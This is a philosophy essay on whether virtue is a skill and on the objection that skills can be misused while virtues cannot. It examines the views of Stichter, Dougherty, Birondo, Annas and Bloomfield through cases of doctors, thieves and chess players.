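*When a virtue is not a virtue* (Piazza, Goodwin and colleagues, 2014) reports four studies in which people distinguished between two kinds of moral trait. They thought better of a terrorist if they learned he was kind, but worse of him if they learned he was dedicated. Both traits improved their opinion of someone good or neutral. The researchers attributed the effect of dedication to what it reveals about a person's commitment to certain values, not to how effective it makes him. This fits Kant's claim that a scoundrel's coolness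 makes him directly more abominable, as well as more dangerous.

Competence has a similar effect. *Moral Character* (2025), a handbook chapter, describes an experiment in which participants preferred moral people to be competent and sociable, but immoral people to be incompetent and unsociable. So people seem to view dedication in a bad person much as they view skill, and to view kindness differently.

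Courage is harder to classify. In research that Goodwin (2015) summarises, people rated how useful 170 traits were for judging someone's moral character. "Courageous" fell into a group with "just" and "honest", which averaged 7.64 on a nine-point scale, while a group of abilities such as "musical" and "logical" averaged 3.94. People evidently find courage more useful than musical ability for judging character, but a trait can be useful in this way because it makes a bad person look worse. A more direct test would describe the same murder twice, once with a killer who is calm on the ledge and once with one who is shaking but goes on, and ask people how brave and how wicked each man is.

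## First reply: judge the performer as well as the performance

Gary Watson contrasted the listless tennis match with the listless rescue, but he weakened the contrast by adding that a half-hearted player can be good at tennis without being, overall, a good tennis player. This is because a good player also has "a commitment to the game, a responsibility to its distinctive demands". In this respect, he says, "good tennis player" works rather like "good human being".

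Stichter uses this remark to answer the misuse objection. He thinks the contrast between virtue and skill disappears if we ask whether someone is a good doctor or a good player, not only how skilled they are.

### Judging the three cases twice

Suppose a surgeon operates superbly when she concentrates, but today she is bored and does the minimum. Her ability hasn't changed, but Stichter thinks we would call her a bad doctor. He says the same of an emergency room doctor who leaves a patient untreated because she doesn't feel like working. A colleague who says the surgeon is "brilliant when she can be bothered" is praising her ability and criticising her commitment.

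Stichter next considers a doctor motivated by love of money, which doesn't count against her expertise. But if it leads her to recommend needless operations, he thinks she is not a good doctor, however expertly she performs them.

Stichter's reply answers the critics only in part, because it changes the example. Their doctor healed people for the wrong reason, whereas Stichter's also mistreats them. Imagine a doctor who cares only about money but works in a hospital whose strict rules never let her recommend a needless operation. Stichter could say that her patients are safe only because of those rules, and that a good doctor's patients would be safe without them. That seems right, but then she is a bad doctor because of what she would do elsewhere, whereas someone who helps others only for selfish reasons is not kind even if those reasons would never lead to harm.

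Stichter compares a chess master who deliberately loses a game with a weaker player who blunders while trying hard to win. The master is more skilled, but the weaker player is better in another way because he is committed to the game.

We can also judge both the performer and the performance in moral cases. Stichter's *The Role of Motivation and Wisdom in Virtues as Skills* gives the example of someone who deals fairly only because it is good for business. The other party is still treated fairly, so we can approve of the deal without admiring the person who made it.

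All this makes virtue and skill look more alike, but it doesn't refute either premise of the misuse objection. Stichter agrees that the chess master is no less skilled for losing on purpose, and that choosing to be cruel counts against a person's kindness. To answer the objection, he has to show that a good player's commitment is part of her skill.

### Motivation and the making of an expert

Stichter does argue that skill and motivation are closely connected. According to the psychological research he cites, expertise takes about ten years or 10,000 hours of practice. Learners have to work on things they can't yet do and look for feedback on their mistakes, because repetition alone is not enough. No one becomes an expert surgeon without trying, whereas people can be rich because of an inheritance or thin because of a fast metabolism. Surgeons who stop practising also get worse.

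Dougherty replies that what a person needs to acquire or keep a skill need not be part of having it. He makes this point first against Annas, who thinks that some skills include a drive to keep improving. The best builder in the world might no longer want to improve, but he would still be the best. He will eventually lose his skill if he stops practising, but he still has it until then.

Expertise requires motivation, but not necessarily the kind that matters for virtue. A surgeon could practise for ten years because she wants to be famous, and an assassin could train just as hard. Both want to get better at what they do, but they don't have to care about anyone else.

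An expert may not even like the activity. Stichter quotes the psychologist Darcia Narvaez, who says that experts desire excellence in their field, just as virtuous people desire excellence in virtue. But Woodcock (2021), in *Thinking the Right Way (at the Right Time) about Virtues and Skills*, points to the tennis player Andre Agassi, who wrote in his memoir that he hated the sport. Agassi also admitted to deliberately losing at least one match because he was afraid his wig might fall off. Woodcock thinks people would naturally be amazed that someone with so little dedication to tennis for its own sake could be so skilled. Agassi's case suggests that someone can reach the top of a sport without loving it. It does not show that experts need no motivation, since he must have wanted to win most of his matches.

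### The retired doctor

Dougherty has two further criticisms about the judgement of performers. One is that a person can be open to judgement for commitment without being committed. A school may grade every pupil for punctuality, but some pupils will still be late every day. Similarly, even if we can judge every skilled person's commitment, some, like the bored surgeon, will have none. Critics say that virtue disposes people to act well and skill does not, and being able to criticise the surgeon does not show that her skill disposes her to do anything.

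The other criticism is that this judgement doesn't apply to some skilled people. A retired doctor may still be able to do everything a working doctor does, but no one calls her a bad doctor for spending her days gardening. So medical skill can't be what makes a working doctor answerable for her commitment to medicine.

If a passenger collapsed on a plane, we would blame a retired doctor who stayed in her seat, but we would also blame an accountant who had taken a first-aid course and did nothing. Both should help because someone needs help and they can give it. They have this duty as human beings, so our blame does not support the objection that the retired doctor still has a doctor's duties.

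### Filling a role well

Dougherty concludes that Stichter was right to look beyond skill but should have looked at roles. On Dougherty's view, being virtuous is like being good in a role that requires skill, such as doctor, cobbler or tennis player. Someone who is good in such a role has the necessary skill and a task that she ought to carry out, and she reliably does it well. In some roles, she is also committed to the activity for its own sake.

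The retired doctor has only the skill. So does someone who is good at tennis and plays now and then to please a friend. He could give up tennis tomorrow without failing at anything he was supposed to do.

The claim about commitment is the most controversial part of the theory. Dougherty asks us to imagine Serena Williams winning Wimbledon and then telling an interviewer that she doesn't care about tennis and played only for the prize money. He thinks this would count against her as a tennis player, though not against her skill. Someone who played just as well and as reliably, but out of commitment to tennis, would be a better tennis player. Similarly, a husband who treats his partner well for some ulterior reason is better than a cruel husband, but not as good as one who is committed to the relationship for its own sake.

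This gives Dougherty an answer to the case that Stichter's example doesn't cover. A doctor who heals only for money is less than ideal as a doctor, even if she never harms anyone. Readers may doubt that the same is true of a plumber who works only for wages. Dougherty can accept this, since he claims only that *some* roles require such commitment.

Dougherty finds a similar idea in Aristotle, who says that the good of a flute-player or a sculptor lies in their characteristic activity, and that the same seems true of a human being. Aristotle is describing people whose business is to play or sculpt, not just anyone who can. But Aristotle also thinks that skilled people work for the sake of what they produce, which Dougherty denies.

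Dougherty's theory deals well with deliberate error. An archer who misses on purpose in a competition is as skilled as before, but he is not being a good archer, because a good archer is committed to hitting the target as well as able to hit it. Deliberate mistakes therefore count against him much as they would against a virtuous person. The theory also has room for something like vice. A bad doctor regularly does her job badly or for the wrong reasons, which is more than a lack of skill.

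However, this answer means giving up the thesis that virtue is a skill. If being virtuous is like being a good archer, and being a good archer takes more than skill at archery, then virtue is more than a skill. Dougherty accepts this, and concludes that virtue is not a skill and that the claim that it is like one is true but limited.

### Is commitment part of the skill?

Birondo thinks defenders of the thesis can avoid this concession. He asks why Watson says only that "good tennis player" works *rather* like "good human being". If being a good tennis player means performing well as a tennis player, playing a match half-heartedly counts against the player's expertise. He calls a bare ability an "anemic" skill and contrasts it with a robust expertise that includes the right motivation.

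Robust expertise also includes good judgement about what the aim of the practice requires in a particular case. For example, a competent patient with an incurable illness may ask to come off life support. Her doctor then has to decide whether pursuing health now means granting the request.

If Birondo is right, the misuse objection's premise about skills is false, because a doctor could not deliberately treat patients badly without losing some of her expertise. He does not need to show that every skill is like this, and he says it doesn't matter if checkers and bricklaying are not.

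Birondo's examples are less decisive. He imagines a surgeon who makes only a half-hearted attempt at a routine life-saving operation and says she could do it if she really wanted to. He compares her to a man who insists he could be faithful to his wife if he really wanted to. The comparison is good, but no one thinks fidelity is just the ability to be faithful, whereas many people think surgical skill is an ability.

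Birondo also tells a story about the basketball player Samuel Dalembert, without vouching for the exact numbers. Before the last game of a season, a coach told Dalembert he would earn a $50,000 bonus if he got 18 more rebounds. Dalembert had been averaging 8.6 a game, and he got all 18 by half-time. Birondo thinks that playing well only for the money counts against Dalembert's expertise. But his play during the rest of the season seems worse. If he had got 18 rebounds by half-time in every game, his coach would have had little reason to care that he did it for money. The story is therefore better evidence about withheld effort than about motives.

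In Birondo's third example, a prosecutor makes procedural errors that cause a mistrial, and a war criminal goes free. He asks whether learning that she made the errors on purpose would restore our confidence in her expertise. We wouldn't want her to prosecute anyone else, but we might now believe that she understands the rules of procedure, which we had reason to doubt when we thought her mistakes were honest.

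Woodcock has the opposite intuition about such cases. He imagines a chess player who wins when she wants the prize, and loses whenever losing pays better, so deftly that nobody notices. He thinks she is a genuine expert. When we want experts to respect the norms of their practice, in his view, we want them to have integrity as well as skill, and we admire the integrity without thinking that the skill requires it. (He does not think his doubts endanger Stichter's main thesis.)

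Part of this disagreement is about the word "expertise". Birondo says that the boxer Roberto Duran's decision to quit during his 1980 championship rematch against Sugar Ray Leonard counted against his expertise, although Duran presumably kept his skill in the anemic sense. So even on Birondo's account, a boxer can lose his commitment and keep his ability. Using "expertise" for both together doesn't make the commitment part of the ability, just as having a special word for honest locksmiths wouldn't make honesty part of knowing how to pick locks.

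A defender could reply that kindness also has two parts, since a nurse might stop caring about her patients but keep her gift for soothing them. This is a good reply and makes the likeness very close, but it matches kindness with the good doctor's skill and commitment together. Medical skill by itself corresponds to the nurse's gift for soothing people, which she can have without being kind.

One could also defend the thesis by arguing that skill requires reliability, and that someone who throws every tenth game does not reliably win. But by a player's reliability we usually mean how often she succeeds when she tries. Otherwise a chess master would become less skilled by deliberately losing to her small daughter every evening.

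In *Comments on Stichter's The Skillfulness of Virtue* (2020), Alfano is more favourable to Stichter and thinks his account of motivation in expertise overcomes earlier challenges to the thesis. Stichter's account does refute the view that people can become experts without caring how well they perform. But it does not remove Dougherty's distinction between what it takes to acquire a skill and what it is to have one.

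In *On Virtues and Skills*, Tanaka (2024) finds that both Stichter and Annas deny that skills are character traits. Annas holds that virtues are character traits, which fits her view that virtue is like a skill but isn't one. Stichter questions whether virtues are character traits, as he must in order to identify them with skills. This considerably weakens his position, because a lasting commitment to the good of others seems very much like a character trait.

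Birondo's version also has a drawback, which he acknowledges. Some philosophers like the virtue-as-skill thesis because they hope research on how people learn ordinary skills will show how to make people more virtuous. If that research concerns only anemic skills, it may show how surgeons learn to operate, but not how to make them care about their patients.

Birondo also tries to explain why Aristotle, who came close to this idea of expertise, did not accept it. Aristotle said that the products of a craft have their goodness in themselves, so it is enough if they turn out well. Birondo suspects that Aristotle was relying on the attitudes of well-bred Athenians, who lived in a slave economy and could easily overlook the spirit in which a craftsman worked. This may explain why Aristotle held the view, but it doesn't show that the view is false.

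### The good thief

Commitment does not solve the problem of bad ends, whether we treat it as part of a skill or as something added to it. Dougherty says that people who are good in a role have the role's own end. A good doctor aims at health and a good cobbler aims at making good shoes, even if neither, in that role, is thinking about life as a whole. He thinks this is enough for the comparison with virtue, and that asking for more means requiring goodness in a role to be moral virtue.

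But Dougherty also allows that some roles harm society, and gives "thief" as an example. Suppose a thief studies every house for weeks, practises on new locks at night, and turns down easier ways of making money because she loves the work. A rival offers her a bribe to set off the alarm during her next burglary, and she refuses. A thief who accepted would be a worse thief, so commitment to the role makes deliberate error count against her, as it does against the archer. Yet this thief is good in her role, and her victims lose more because of it.

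Birondo's account of expertise has the same result. He says that drug cartel hitmen could have genuine expertise in his sense, but denies that their apparent courage is real. *Knowing How to be Vicious* (Matthews 2026) argues that practical know-how can be part of how some intellectual vices develop and show themselves. Bad people can also have something to learn and work hard at learning it.

Commitment to a decent role does rule out some bad ends. A doctor committed to her patients' health will not poison them. Annas, in *Reply to* (2021), an answer to several commentators, goes further and says that a doctor who murders with her skill is directing the skill itself away from its proper end. But a role's own end can serve a harmful purpose. Suppose an army doctor treats the sergeant's wounded men with great care, and they return to the bridge and hold it while the regime deports the people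 of the town. The doctor is committed to health and has not misdirected medicine, but his work helps the deportation. So a role's end excludes only the bad ends that conflict with it, and the thief's role does not exclude theft.

Dougherty could answer that he never meant to count thieves as virtuous. He takes virtue to be goodness in the role of human being, whose end is living well, and a good thief is bad in that role. No one can leave the role, either. Birondo similarly says that a gap remains between virtue and expertise, because people can choose whether to be doctors or musicians but not whether to be human.

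This answer is consistent, but it means virtue avoids bad ends because of *what* the virtuous person is committed to. A man could be wholly committed to living well and think it consists in getting rich by any means. To explain why he is not virtuous, we need to know what living well includes and why it rules out robbing people. Woodcock doubts that the idea of living well is definite enough to guide us. We can't use it to work out how much to give to Oxfam nearly as well as a chess expert can work out how to win.

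Schuster, in *The Skill Model* (2023), raises a related problem for philosophers who think that virtuous people work out what to do through good practical reasoning rather than by conforming to an independent moral standard. He argues that skills are a helpful model for virtue only if we judge people by standards that don't depend on the people being judged. The rules of tennis determine who has won a point, however committed the players are. If there were no such standard for good action, we could not tell a good person from someone equally committed to the wrong things.

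Stichter agrees that commitment is not enough. Someone could become an expert at deceptive advertising and meet all the demands of that practice, and someone else could devote himself to being the best Nazi he can be. Stichter (2023) argues that people need practical wisdom to examine their own ideas of a flourishing life, because otherwise they might pursue a corrupt conception of morality.

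## Second reply: virtue as a skill with a good end built in

The devoted thief shows that commitment does not keep people from harmful goals. A defender of the virtue-as-skill thesis can respond that virtue is a special skill whose end is always good. If even one skill is like this, it is false that people can misuse every skill, and the misuse objection fails even though doctors can use their skill to poison people.

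Defenders disagree about where the good end comes from. It may be the person's own happiness, which everyone already wants. It may belong to the skill itself, as health belongs to medicine. Or it may come from practical wisdom, the ability to judge what is worth pursuing.

### A skill that no one wants to misuse

Stichter (2007), in *Ethical Expertise*, describes Annas as defending a Socratic model, on which virtue is what the Stoics, a later Greek school, called the skill of living. Bloomfield (2000), in *Virtue Epistemology and the Epistemology of Virtue*, defends a similar view. He explains that the Greeks believed in a final end, something we want for itself and aim at in everything else we do. They agreed that this end is *eudaimonia*, or happiness in the sense of a life that goes well, but disagreed about what such a life contains. Bloomfield thinks virtuous people are experts at living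 well who can justify what they do by principles about what makes human beings flourish.

Suppose justice is part of this skill. Aristotle said that medicine can produce either health or disease, and that the doctor's desire determines which. The skill of living might also be able to produce either a happy life or a miserable one. A doctor may have a motive for wanting a patient dead, but if everyone wants to be happy, no one who has the skill of living will use it to make their own life go badly.

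This would explain why no one does injustice willingly, which the *Hippias Minor* leaves unexplained. It also requires no strange new kind of skill. Justice would be a two-way power like medicine, and people would never misuse it because they would never want to.

The explanation depends on two assumptions that are hard to accept. One is that people always act for the sake of their own happiness, as they understand it. A man who drives home drunk from his wife's funeral may not care what happens to him. A father who confesses to his daughter's crime may expect to be miserable in prison. Socrates could say that each man is choosing what seems to him the least bad life, but if we say this whatever anyone does, then "everyone wants to be happy" means little more than that people do what they choose to do.

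The other assumption is that injustice always makes the unjust person's life worse. Otherwise an expert at living would cheat whenever cheating benefited him. If the stolen money made the fraudulent bookkeeper happy, he used the skill of living very well when he emptied the old woman's account.

According to Bloomfield, Socrates and the Stoics thought that virtue is enough for happiness, so nothing can spoil a virtuous person's life. Aristotelians think happiness also takes some money, health and freedom. The two sides disagree about people like Priam, the legendary king of Troy who lost his sons and his city. Bloomfield says that if Priam was truly virtuous, these misfortunes did not affect the quality of his life. He admits that this is absurd by the standards of common sense, but replies that common sense comes from people who are not fully virtuous. Beginners at any skill need supports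 that experts can do without, so they assume that everyone needs them.

This reply disqualifies anyone who disagrees with it. The comparison with skill doesn't help much either, since even an expert navigator needs a ship.

The disagreement about Priam affects whether people have a motive to misuse justice. Suppose a regime threatens to imprison a just woman and take away her children unless she signs a false statement against her neighbour. If virtue is enough for happiness, she has every reason to refuse. But if happiness also requires freedom and the company of her children, she can't be happy whatever she does, and her desire for happiness gives her much less reason to protect the neighbour. (In a passage that Dougherty quotes, Aristotle says a good person can never become wretched, so she might still have something to lose.)

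We also hope that she refuses because of what the statement would do to her neighbour, and not for the sake of her own happiness. A defender can answer that treating her neighbour justly is *part* of a happy life, so her motive isn't selfish. But then her concern for her neighbour keeps her from signing. Many people who want to be happy lack this concern, so the universal desire for happiness no longer explains why no one misuses justice.

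### Medicine in the strict sense

In Book I of Plato's *Republic*, the good end is part of the craft itself. Thrasymachus, a teacher of rhetoric, claims that justice is whatever benefits the stronger, by which he means the rulers. Socrates points out that rulers sometimes mistakenly pass laws that harm themselves. Thrasymachus replies that no craftsman, strictly speaking, makes mistakes. He says that someone who gets a treatment wrong is not a doctor at that moment, because his knowledge has failed him.

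Socrates adopts this strict way of speaking, and Thrasymachus agrees with him that a doctor in the strict sense is someone who treats the sick, not someone who makes money. Socrates then argues that medicine aims at the good of the body and horsemanship at the good of horses, so every craft aims at the good of whatever is in its care. He concludes that a ruler in the strict sense will aim at the good of his subjects.

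If this is right, a poisoner uses medical knowledge but is not practising medicine, just as a judge who takes bribes is not practising justice. Skill and virtue would then be alike in that no one could misuse either.

However, Thrasymachus's reason for speaking strictly does not support this conclusion. He excluded the doctor who makes mistakes because that doctor's knowledge has failed, which is not true of the poisoner. To exclude the poisoner as well, Socrates needs a stricter sense of "doctor" that also covers the person's aim. The poisoner could reply that he knows everything the strict doctor knows and is merely not interested in the patient's health.

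Thrasymachus objects that shepherds fatten sheep for their own benefit or their master's. Socrates answers that crafts differ in what they provide. Medicine provides health, navigation provides safety at sea, and a separate craft of wage-earning provides wages. Navigation does not become medicine when a sailor's health improves at sea. Similarly, a doctor who charges a fee is practising wage-earning alongside medicine.

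This explains the doctor who heals only for money. She practises two crafts, only one of which aims at health. But it also shows that a person can practise a craft without sharing its aim, as this doctor does when she cares only about her fee. If justice were a craft of this kind, it would aim at other people's good, but a just man might care only about being paid. The misuse objection concerns what the *craftsman* may want, and Socrates has built the good end only into the craft.

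It also isn't true that every craft benefits the thing it deals with, since butchers don't benefit pigs and rat-catchers don't benefit rats. Nor does a craft have a good end just because it serves a customer, as butchery does, because assassins serve customers too.

### The torturer and the tennis player

Stichter thinks that virtues are the moral subset of skills and differ from other skills because they require practical wisdom. He does not claim that every skill has a good end.

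Zagzebski's answer to James Wallace is compatible with this view. If every virtue could be a skill without every skill being a virtue, the worthless skills Wallace pointed to don't show that virtues aren't skills, just as venomous snakes don't show that grass snakes aren't snakes. Practical wisdom is concerned with what is good and bad for people, so it also seems to meet Stichter's condition that whatever sets virtues apart from other skills must come from morality.

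Stichter uses the expert torturer and the tennis player to show what practical wisdom adds. The torturer can meet all the demands of his practice without it. If he acquired it, he would see that he ought to stop, but he would not become a better torturer.

Before setting out for her match, the tennis player who stops at the car accident might have asked herself whether to play her hardest that day. Stichter says this question is only about her commitment to tennis, and that she can answer it without considering what tennis is worth. At the roadside she has to compare playing tennis with saving lives, and nothing she learned on the court will help her. Tennis has a fixed aim, winning, and being good at it does not include knowing when to give up that aim for something more important.

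In both examples practical wisdom comes from outside the skill and interrupts it. This is a problem if the examples are supposed to show how wisdom works within a virtue. Bloomfield mentions a case in which Nazis at the door demand to know where Jews are hiding. An honest person with practical wisdom will lie to them. If honesty is like tennis, her wisdom has interrupted her honesty, just as the player's wisdom interrupted her journey to the match. Honesty would then be a skill that can serve a terrible end whenever wisdom doesn't interrupt it. To avoid this, Stichter needs wisdom to be part of honesty, so that knowing when to lie is one of the things an honest person is good at, but then honesty is not much like tennis.

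Bloomfield prefers to treat such judgements as part of the skill. Beginners follow general rules, he says, but experts know when to break them. A nutritionist, for example, may break a rule of good eating for a patient who tends to be anaemic, but does so for the sake of the patient's health, which was the point of the rule. The person at the door gives up telling the truth in order to save lives. This resembles the nutritionist's decision only if honesty serves some wider end, such as living well. Bloomfield accepts that it does, so his answer again relies on the skill of living and its assumptions about happiness.

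Dougherty has a different complaint about Stichter's use of Zagzebski's answer. That answer shows that skill and virtue don't have to cover exactly the same cases. But to make them alike in this respect, we would need to find something in skill that corresponds to practical wisdom.

Virtue could also be skill guided by practical wisdom without itself being a skill, just as a violin together with a violinist is not a special kind of violin. Skill together with wisdom might still be a special kind of skill, but Zagzebski's answer gives no reason to think so.

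### Cleverness and practical wisdom

Whether wisdom could be part of a skill depends on what wisdom is. In Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle distinguishes it from cleverness, the ability to find and carry out the means to any goal we set ourselves. Cleverness deserves praise if the goal is noble, but is "mere smartness" if the goal is bad. He says that a clever bad man will get what he planned, and so in one sense will have deliberated correctly, but what he gets will be a great evil.

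The fraudulent bookkeeper was clever in this sense. He worked out that he needed the old woman's trust, and he judged how long it would take to gain and when to act. An honest bookkeeper might need to be just as clever to protect her savings. Aristotle says that practical wisdom requires cleverness but is not the same thing.

According to Stichter, the philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse raises the worry that practical wisdom is simply cleverness with a good goal. If it were, a wise person would have the same ability as a clever villain and merely happen to want something better.

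Aristotle thinks that practical reasoning starts from a view about what is best, and that only a good person can see this correctly, because wickedness distorts our judgment about it. On his account, a villain is mistaken about what is worth having, rather than just pursuing a different goal equally well. Aristotle concludes that no one can be practically wise without being good.

Suppose a bank hires the fraudster to protect the old woman's savings. He is as ingenious as ever, and in his first month he catches two swindlers. Then she asks him to help her give half the money to her granddaughter, who wants to train as a nurse. His job is to protect the savings, so he finds a legal obstacle. A wise bookkeeper would understand that the savings are there to help the old woman live as she wants to, and that this may include giving them away. The fraudster now has a good goal, but he does not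 understand what makes it good, so he goes wrong when protecting the money no longer helps its owner.

Birondo warns against equating skill with cleverness. Cleverness can serve any goal, whereas a skill such as medicine is organized around a particular end, health. Medicine also requires judgement about what health demands in a particular case. But a doctor can make that judgement without knowing how much health matters compared with everything else in a patient's life, and a person with practical wisdom has to answer questions of that kind.

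Aristotle's account creates a difficulty for Stichter's version, however. According to Aristotle, virtue gives us the right goal, and practical wisdom finds the right way to reach it. If so, we can't explain virtue as a skill plus practical wisdom, because that wisdom already depends on virtue for its goal. Aristotle also describes practical wisdom as a true grasp of the end, which suits Stichter better. Perhaps people acquire wisdom and virtue together, a little at a time. Even then, we could not train people in a morally neutral skill first and add the wisdom separately later.

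### Healing-medicine

All three versions may rule out the misuse of virtue only by definition. Suppose we define "healing-medicine" as the skill of medicine when it is used only to heal. A doctor who poisons a patient is then not using healing-medicine, so no one can misuse it, but patients are no safer than before. If this is why no one can misuse justice, the defender has not discovered anything about justice.

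Stichter makes a similar complaint about Annas, who holds that a genuine skill requires a grasp of general principles and that an expert must be able to explain her decisions by them. An obvious objection is that someone could learn plumbing just by watching an old plumber at work. Annas replies that Socrates is interested in genuine skills, not in our ordinary idea of a skill. Stichter points out that this reply becomes a problem if Annas uses it to dismiss every counterexample by definition. A defender who says that the poisoner was not really practising medicine, or that torture is not one of the moral skills, runs the same risk.

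Stichter's own condition does not remove the risk. It prevents defenders from inventing arbitrary exceptions by requiring that whatever is special about virtue come from morality. But healing-medicine would pass a similar test, even though it is not a separate skill that good doctors have learned and poisoners have not. Medicine is about health, so singling out the medicine that heals is not arbitrary.

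The definition of healing-medicine is also ambiguous. It could mean medicine *while* a doctor is using it to heal. A doctor who cures a child in the morning and poisons a rival in the afternoon would then lose healing-medicine in between, although neither her knowledge nor her character has changed. Or it could mean medical skill *together with* a lasting wish to heal. This is a real condition, and hospitals would be wise to look for it when hiring. But it is the wish that protects patients, because a doctor who lost it would still have all her medical skill.

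A guarantee that holds by definition is not always trivial. By definition, no one can know something false, but knowing the way home is still different from guessing it. Similarly, practical wisdom may be right about ends by definition and still be a real achievement.

Stichter's version has a problem because, as Birondo points out, people can consider how their work fits into a good life without having practical wisdom, since there are many conceptions of a good life. The torturer might think about this for a year and conclude that his work keeps the country safe and feeds his family. He has reflected on his ends but reached the wrong answer. Practical wisdom excludes his practice because it means judging ends *correctly*. That definition is fine, but a defender still has to show that judging ends correctly is part of a skill, rather than something a skilled person may also happen to do.

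### How an end changes what counts as a reason

A defender can answer that healing-medicine just adds to medicine a wish to heal, whereas the end of a virtue shapes the whole ability, including what a just or kind person notices and treats as a reason. Stichter quotes Darcia Narvaez's claim that learning a skill changes a person's "perceptions, attention, desires, and intuitions".

In *Virtue, Skill and Vice*, Annas (2016) develops this idea by asking how people learn to be vicious. She objects to the suggestion that cruel and tactful people have learned the same skill and use it for different ends, because she thinks it wrongly separates the aim of becoming a good person from the long process of learning to be one.

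Annas accepts that people can use an ordinary skill for a bad end. A good painter may produce kitsch because it sells, and a good cricketer may take money from gamblers to play badly at an agreed point in a match. She contrasts them with pupils who learn to paint only to sell kitsch, or who practise losing as much as winning. In her view, these pupils have not fully acquired the skill, because they have never learned to let its standards guide what they do.

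She then describes a son who learns the family business from his honest father. The son pays attention only to how much money each method makes, and he notices ways of cheating clients that had never occurred to his father. The father also wanted to make money, but his honesty limited how he did it. The son learns the same marketing and business methods without that limit. Annas adds that vicious people come to resent having to be fair and to enjoy getting away with unfairness. As they care less about fairness, they become more confident that it is for losers.

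This makes honesty look very different from medicine. The healer and the poisoner may know all the same facts and differ only in what they want, but the honest father and his dishonest son see different opportunities in the same accounts and feel differently about them.

But what people notice does not settle the matter. If the father took a course on fraud to protect his clients, he would see every opportunity that his son sees and be just as honest as before. Chess also trains people to see things that beginners miss, and a master who is losing on purpose uses that training to pick a convincing mistake. So a skill can change how a person sees a situation and still be misused.

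What people treat as a reason is a better test. A chess master normally has a reason not to play a move that would lose her queen for nothing. If she has taken a bribe to lose, she may treat that loss as a reason to play the move, and she is no worse at chess. But if a man often treats the humiliation a joke would cause his sister as a reason to tell it, he isn't kind, however well he understands her. Someone can reverse the usual reasons and keep a skill, but not kindness, because being kind consists partly in treating other people's pain as a reason not to cause it.

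This gives the defender an answer to the healing-medicine objection, since it identifies something about kind people and not just about the word "kindness". But the answer depends on how kind people respond to others now, whereas Annas suggests that it depends on how they learned to respond. If the father starts cheating his clients at sixty-five, after forty years of honest trading, he is no longer honest, even though he learned the business in the right way.

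### Whether the result is still a skill

The same answer threatens the virtue-as-skill thesis. If kindness includes treating other people's pain as a reason to act, and ordinary skills include nothing comparable, kindness seems to be more than a skill.

John Hacker-Wright resists the skill model on similar grounds in "Skill, Practical Wisdom, and Ethical Naturalism" (2015). According to Dougherty, he argues that virtue requires practical wisdom and skill does not, and that motives matter for virtue but not for skill. Stichter agrees that virtue requires practical wisdom and other skills do not, but he concludes that virtues are *special* skills, while Hacker-Wright concludes that they are not skills at all. Birondo thinks his own account of expertise avoids Hacker-Wright's argument because it already includes motivation. But the boxer who quits a fight still has his boxing ability, which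 is a skill in the ordinary sense and does not include the motivation.

Zagzebski's answer to Wallace doesn't settle whether Stichter or Hacker-Wright is right. Grass snakes and venomous snakes are both snakes because they share whatever makes something a snake. Likewise, virtues are skills only if they consist in what makes something a skill, a learned ability to bring about results. Kindness partly consists in such abilities, since kind people are usually good at comforting and helping others. But it also involves caring about other people, which doesn't seem to be an ability to bring anything about. A woman who can no longer move or speak after a stroke may care about her family as much as ever, although she can do almost nothing for them.

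A defender could point out that people learn to care, and that some learn it better than others. But people also learn to trust their neighbours or to fear dogs, and neither is a skill.

Annas concedes that virtue involves more than skill, especially in its orientation to the good. In her account, practical skill is a model for how people learn to be virtuous and for the intelligence they show when they act. Virtue does not get its good end from being a skill. This view is plausible, but it is the moderate claim that virtue is like a skill, which the misuse objection does not attack.

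Bloomfield defends the stronger claim, although he says he has no proof of it. He uses *phronesis* to mean a general ability to diagnose and solve problems, which doctors, navigators and chess players share with virtuous people. For example, if we see youths burning a cat for fun, we diagnose their action as wrong, much as a doctor can tell that a friend who is out of breath on the stairs is unfit.

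This makes it easy to see how virtues could be skills, but *phronesis* in this sense is closer to what Aristotle calls cleverness than to what he calls practical wisdom. Bloomfield says the doctor may speak to the friend or say nothing, depending on their friendship and the doctor's obligations. So the diagnosis does not settle what the doctor will do, and the torturer needs to be good at diagnosis too. Bloomfield can exclude the torturer only by relying on the end of the skill of living, which is human flourishing.

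But anyone who knows what makes people flourish also knows how to prevent it. An interrogator who understands how much people need sleep, company and someone to trust knows what to take away from a prisoner. His desire for his own happiness gives him a reason to use this knowledge well in his own life. That desire protects the prisoner only if making other people miserable always makes the interrogator's own life worse.

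## The abilities within virtue that can be misused

The interrogator knows many of the same things as a good nurse. This suggests a middle position, on which virtues rely on skills but are not skills themselves. A kind person needs abilities such as reading faces and choosing words, and a cruel person can use the same abilities to do harm. These are *moral skills*, which help a good person act well but are not themselves virtues.

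### Skills that go with virtues

Zagzebski lists skills that people with particular virtues might have. The table gives some of her examples, with an invented bad use for each.

| Virtue | Moral skill | A bad use |
|---|---|---|
| Compassion | Knowing what to say to the bereaved | A swindler befriends a new widow |
| Fairness | Knowing how to grade students' work | A teacher marks down a pupil he dislikes by just too little for anyone to notice |
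| Generosity | Giving without embarrassing the recipient | A builder makes a bribe feel like a present from a friend |
| Moral wisdom | Knowing how to talk to a young person, at school or in a street gang | A drug dealer recruits a lonely boy |
| Courage | Knowing how to stand up to a tormentor | A fraudster faces down the investors he has cheated |

Zagzebski adds that honesty involves skill in communicating without misleading people. An estate agent may know that buyers will take "I've never seen it leak" to mean that the roof is sound. If the roof is bad, she can use this knowledge to avoid misleading them or to mislead them on purpose.

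Some virtues, such as humility and sincerity, may have no skills of their own, while the skill of tact helps with many virtues. Zagzebski also notes that "self-control" can mean either the virtue of temperance or the abilities people use to control themselves. The fraudulent bookkeeper had these abilities, but that doesn't show he had the virtue.

Zagzebski's definition of virtue requires both a characteristic motivation and reliable success because we ordinarily judge people by their motives but also want them to make the world better. Good motives don't always lead to success. For example, she says that a woman with a dependent personality can quite easily want to be autonomous but will find it much harder to be so. Moral skills help people with good motives to succeed.

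Yet Zagzebski also says that someone can have a virtue and lack the corresponding skills, which seems inconsistent with her requirement of reliable success. Perhaps she means that a person can lack some of them. A man who never knows what to say at funerals may still help the family a great deal by cooking and looking after the children. If he were bad at every kind of help, he would not meet her definition.

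A missing skill can also cast doubt on a person's motive. Zagzebski thinks a fair person who becomes a teacher will want to learn to grade properly, and that we will doubt the fairness of a teacher who doesn't learn. This doubt would be unreasonable on the teacher's first day but hard to avoid after ten years.

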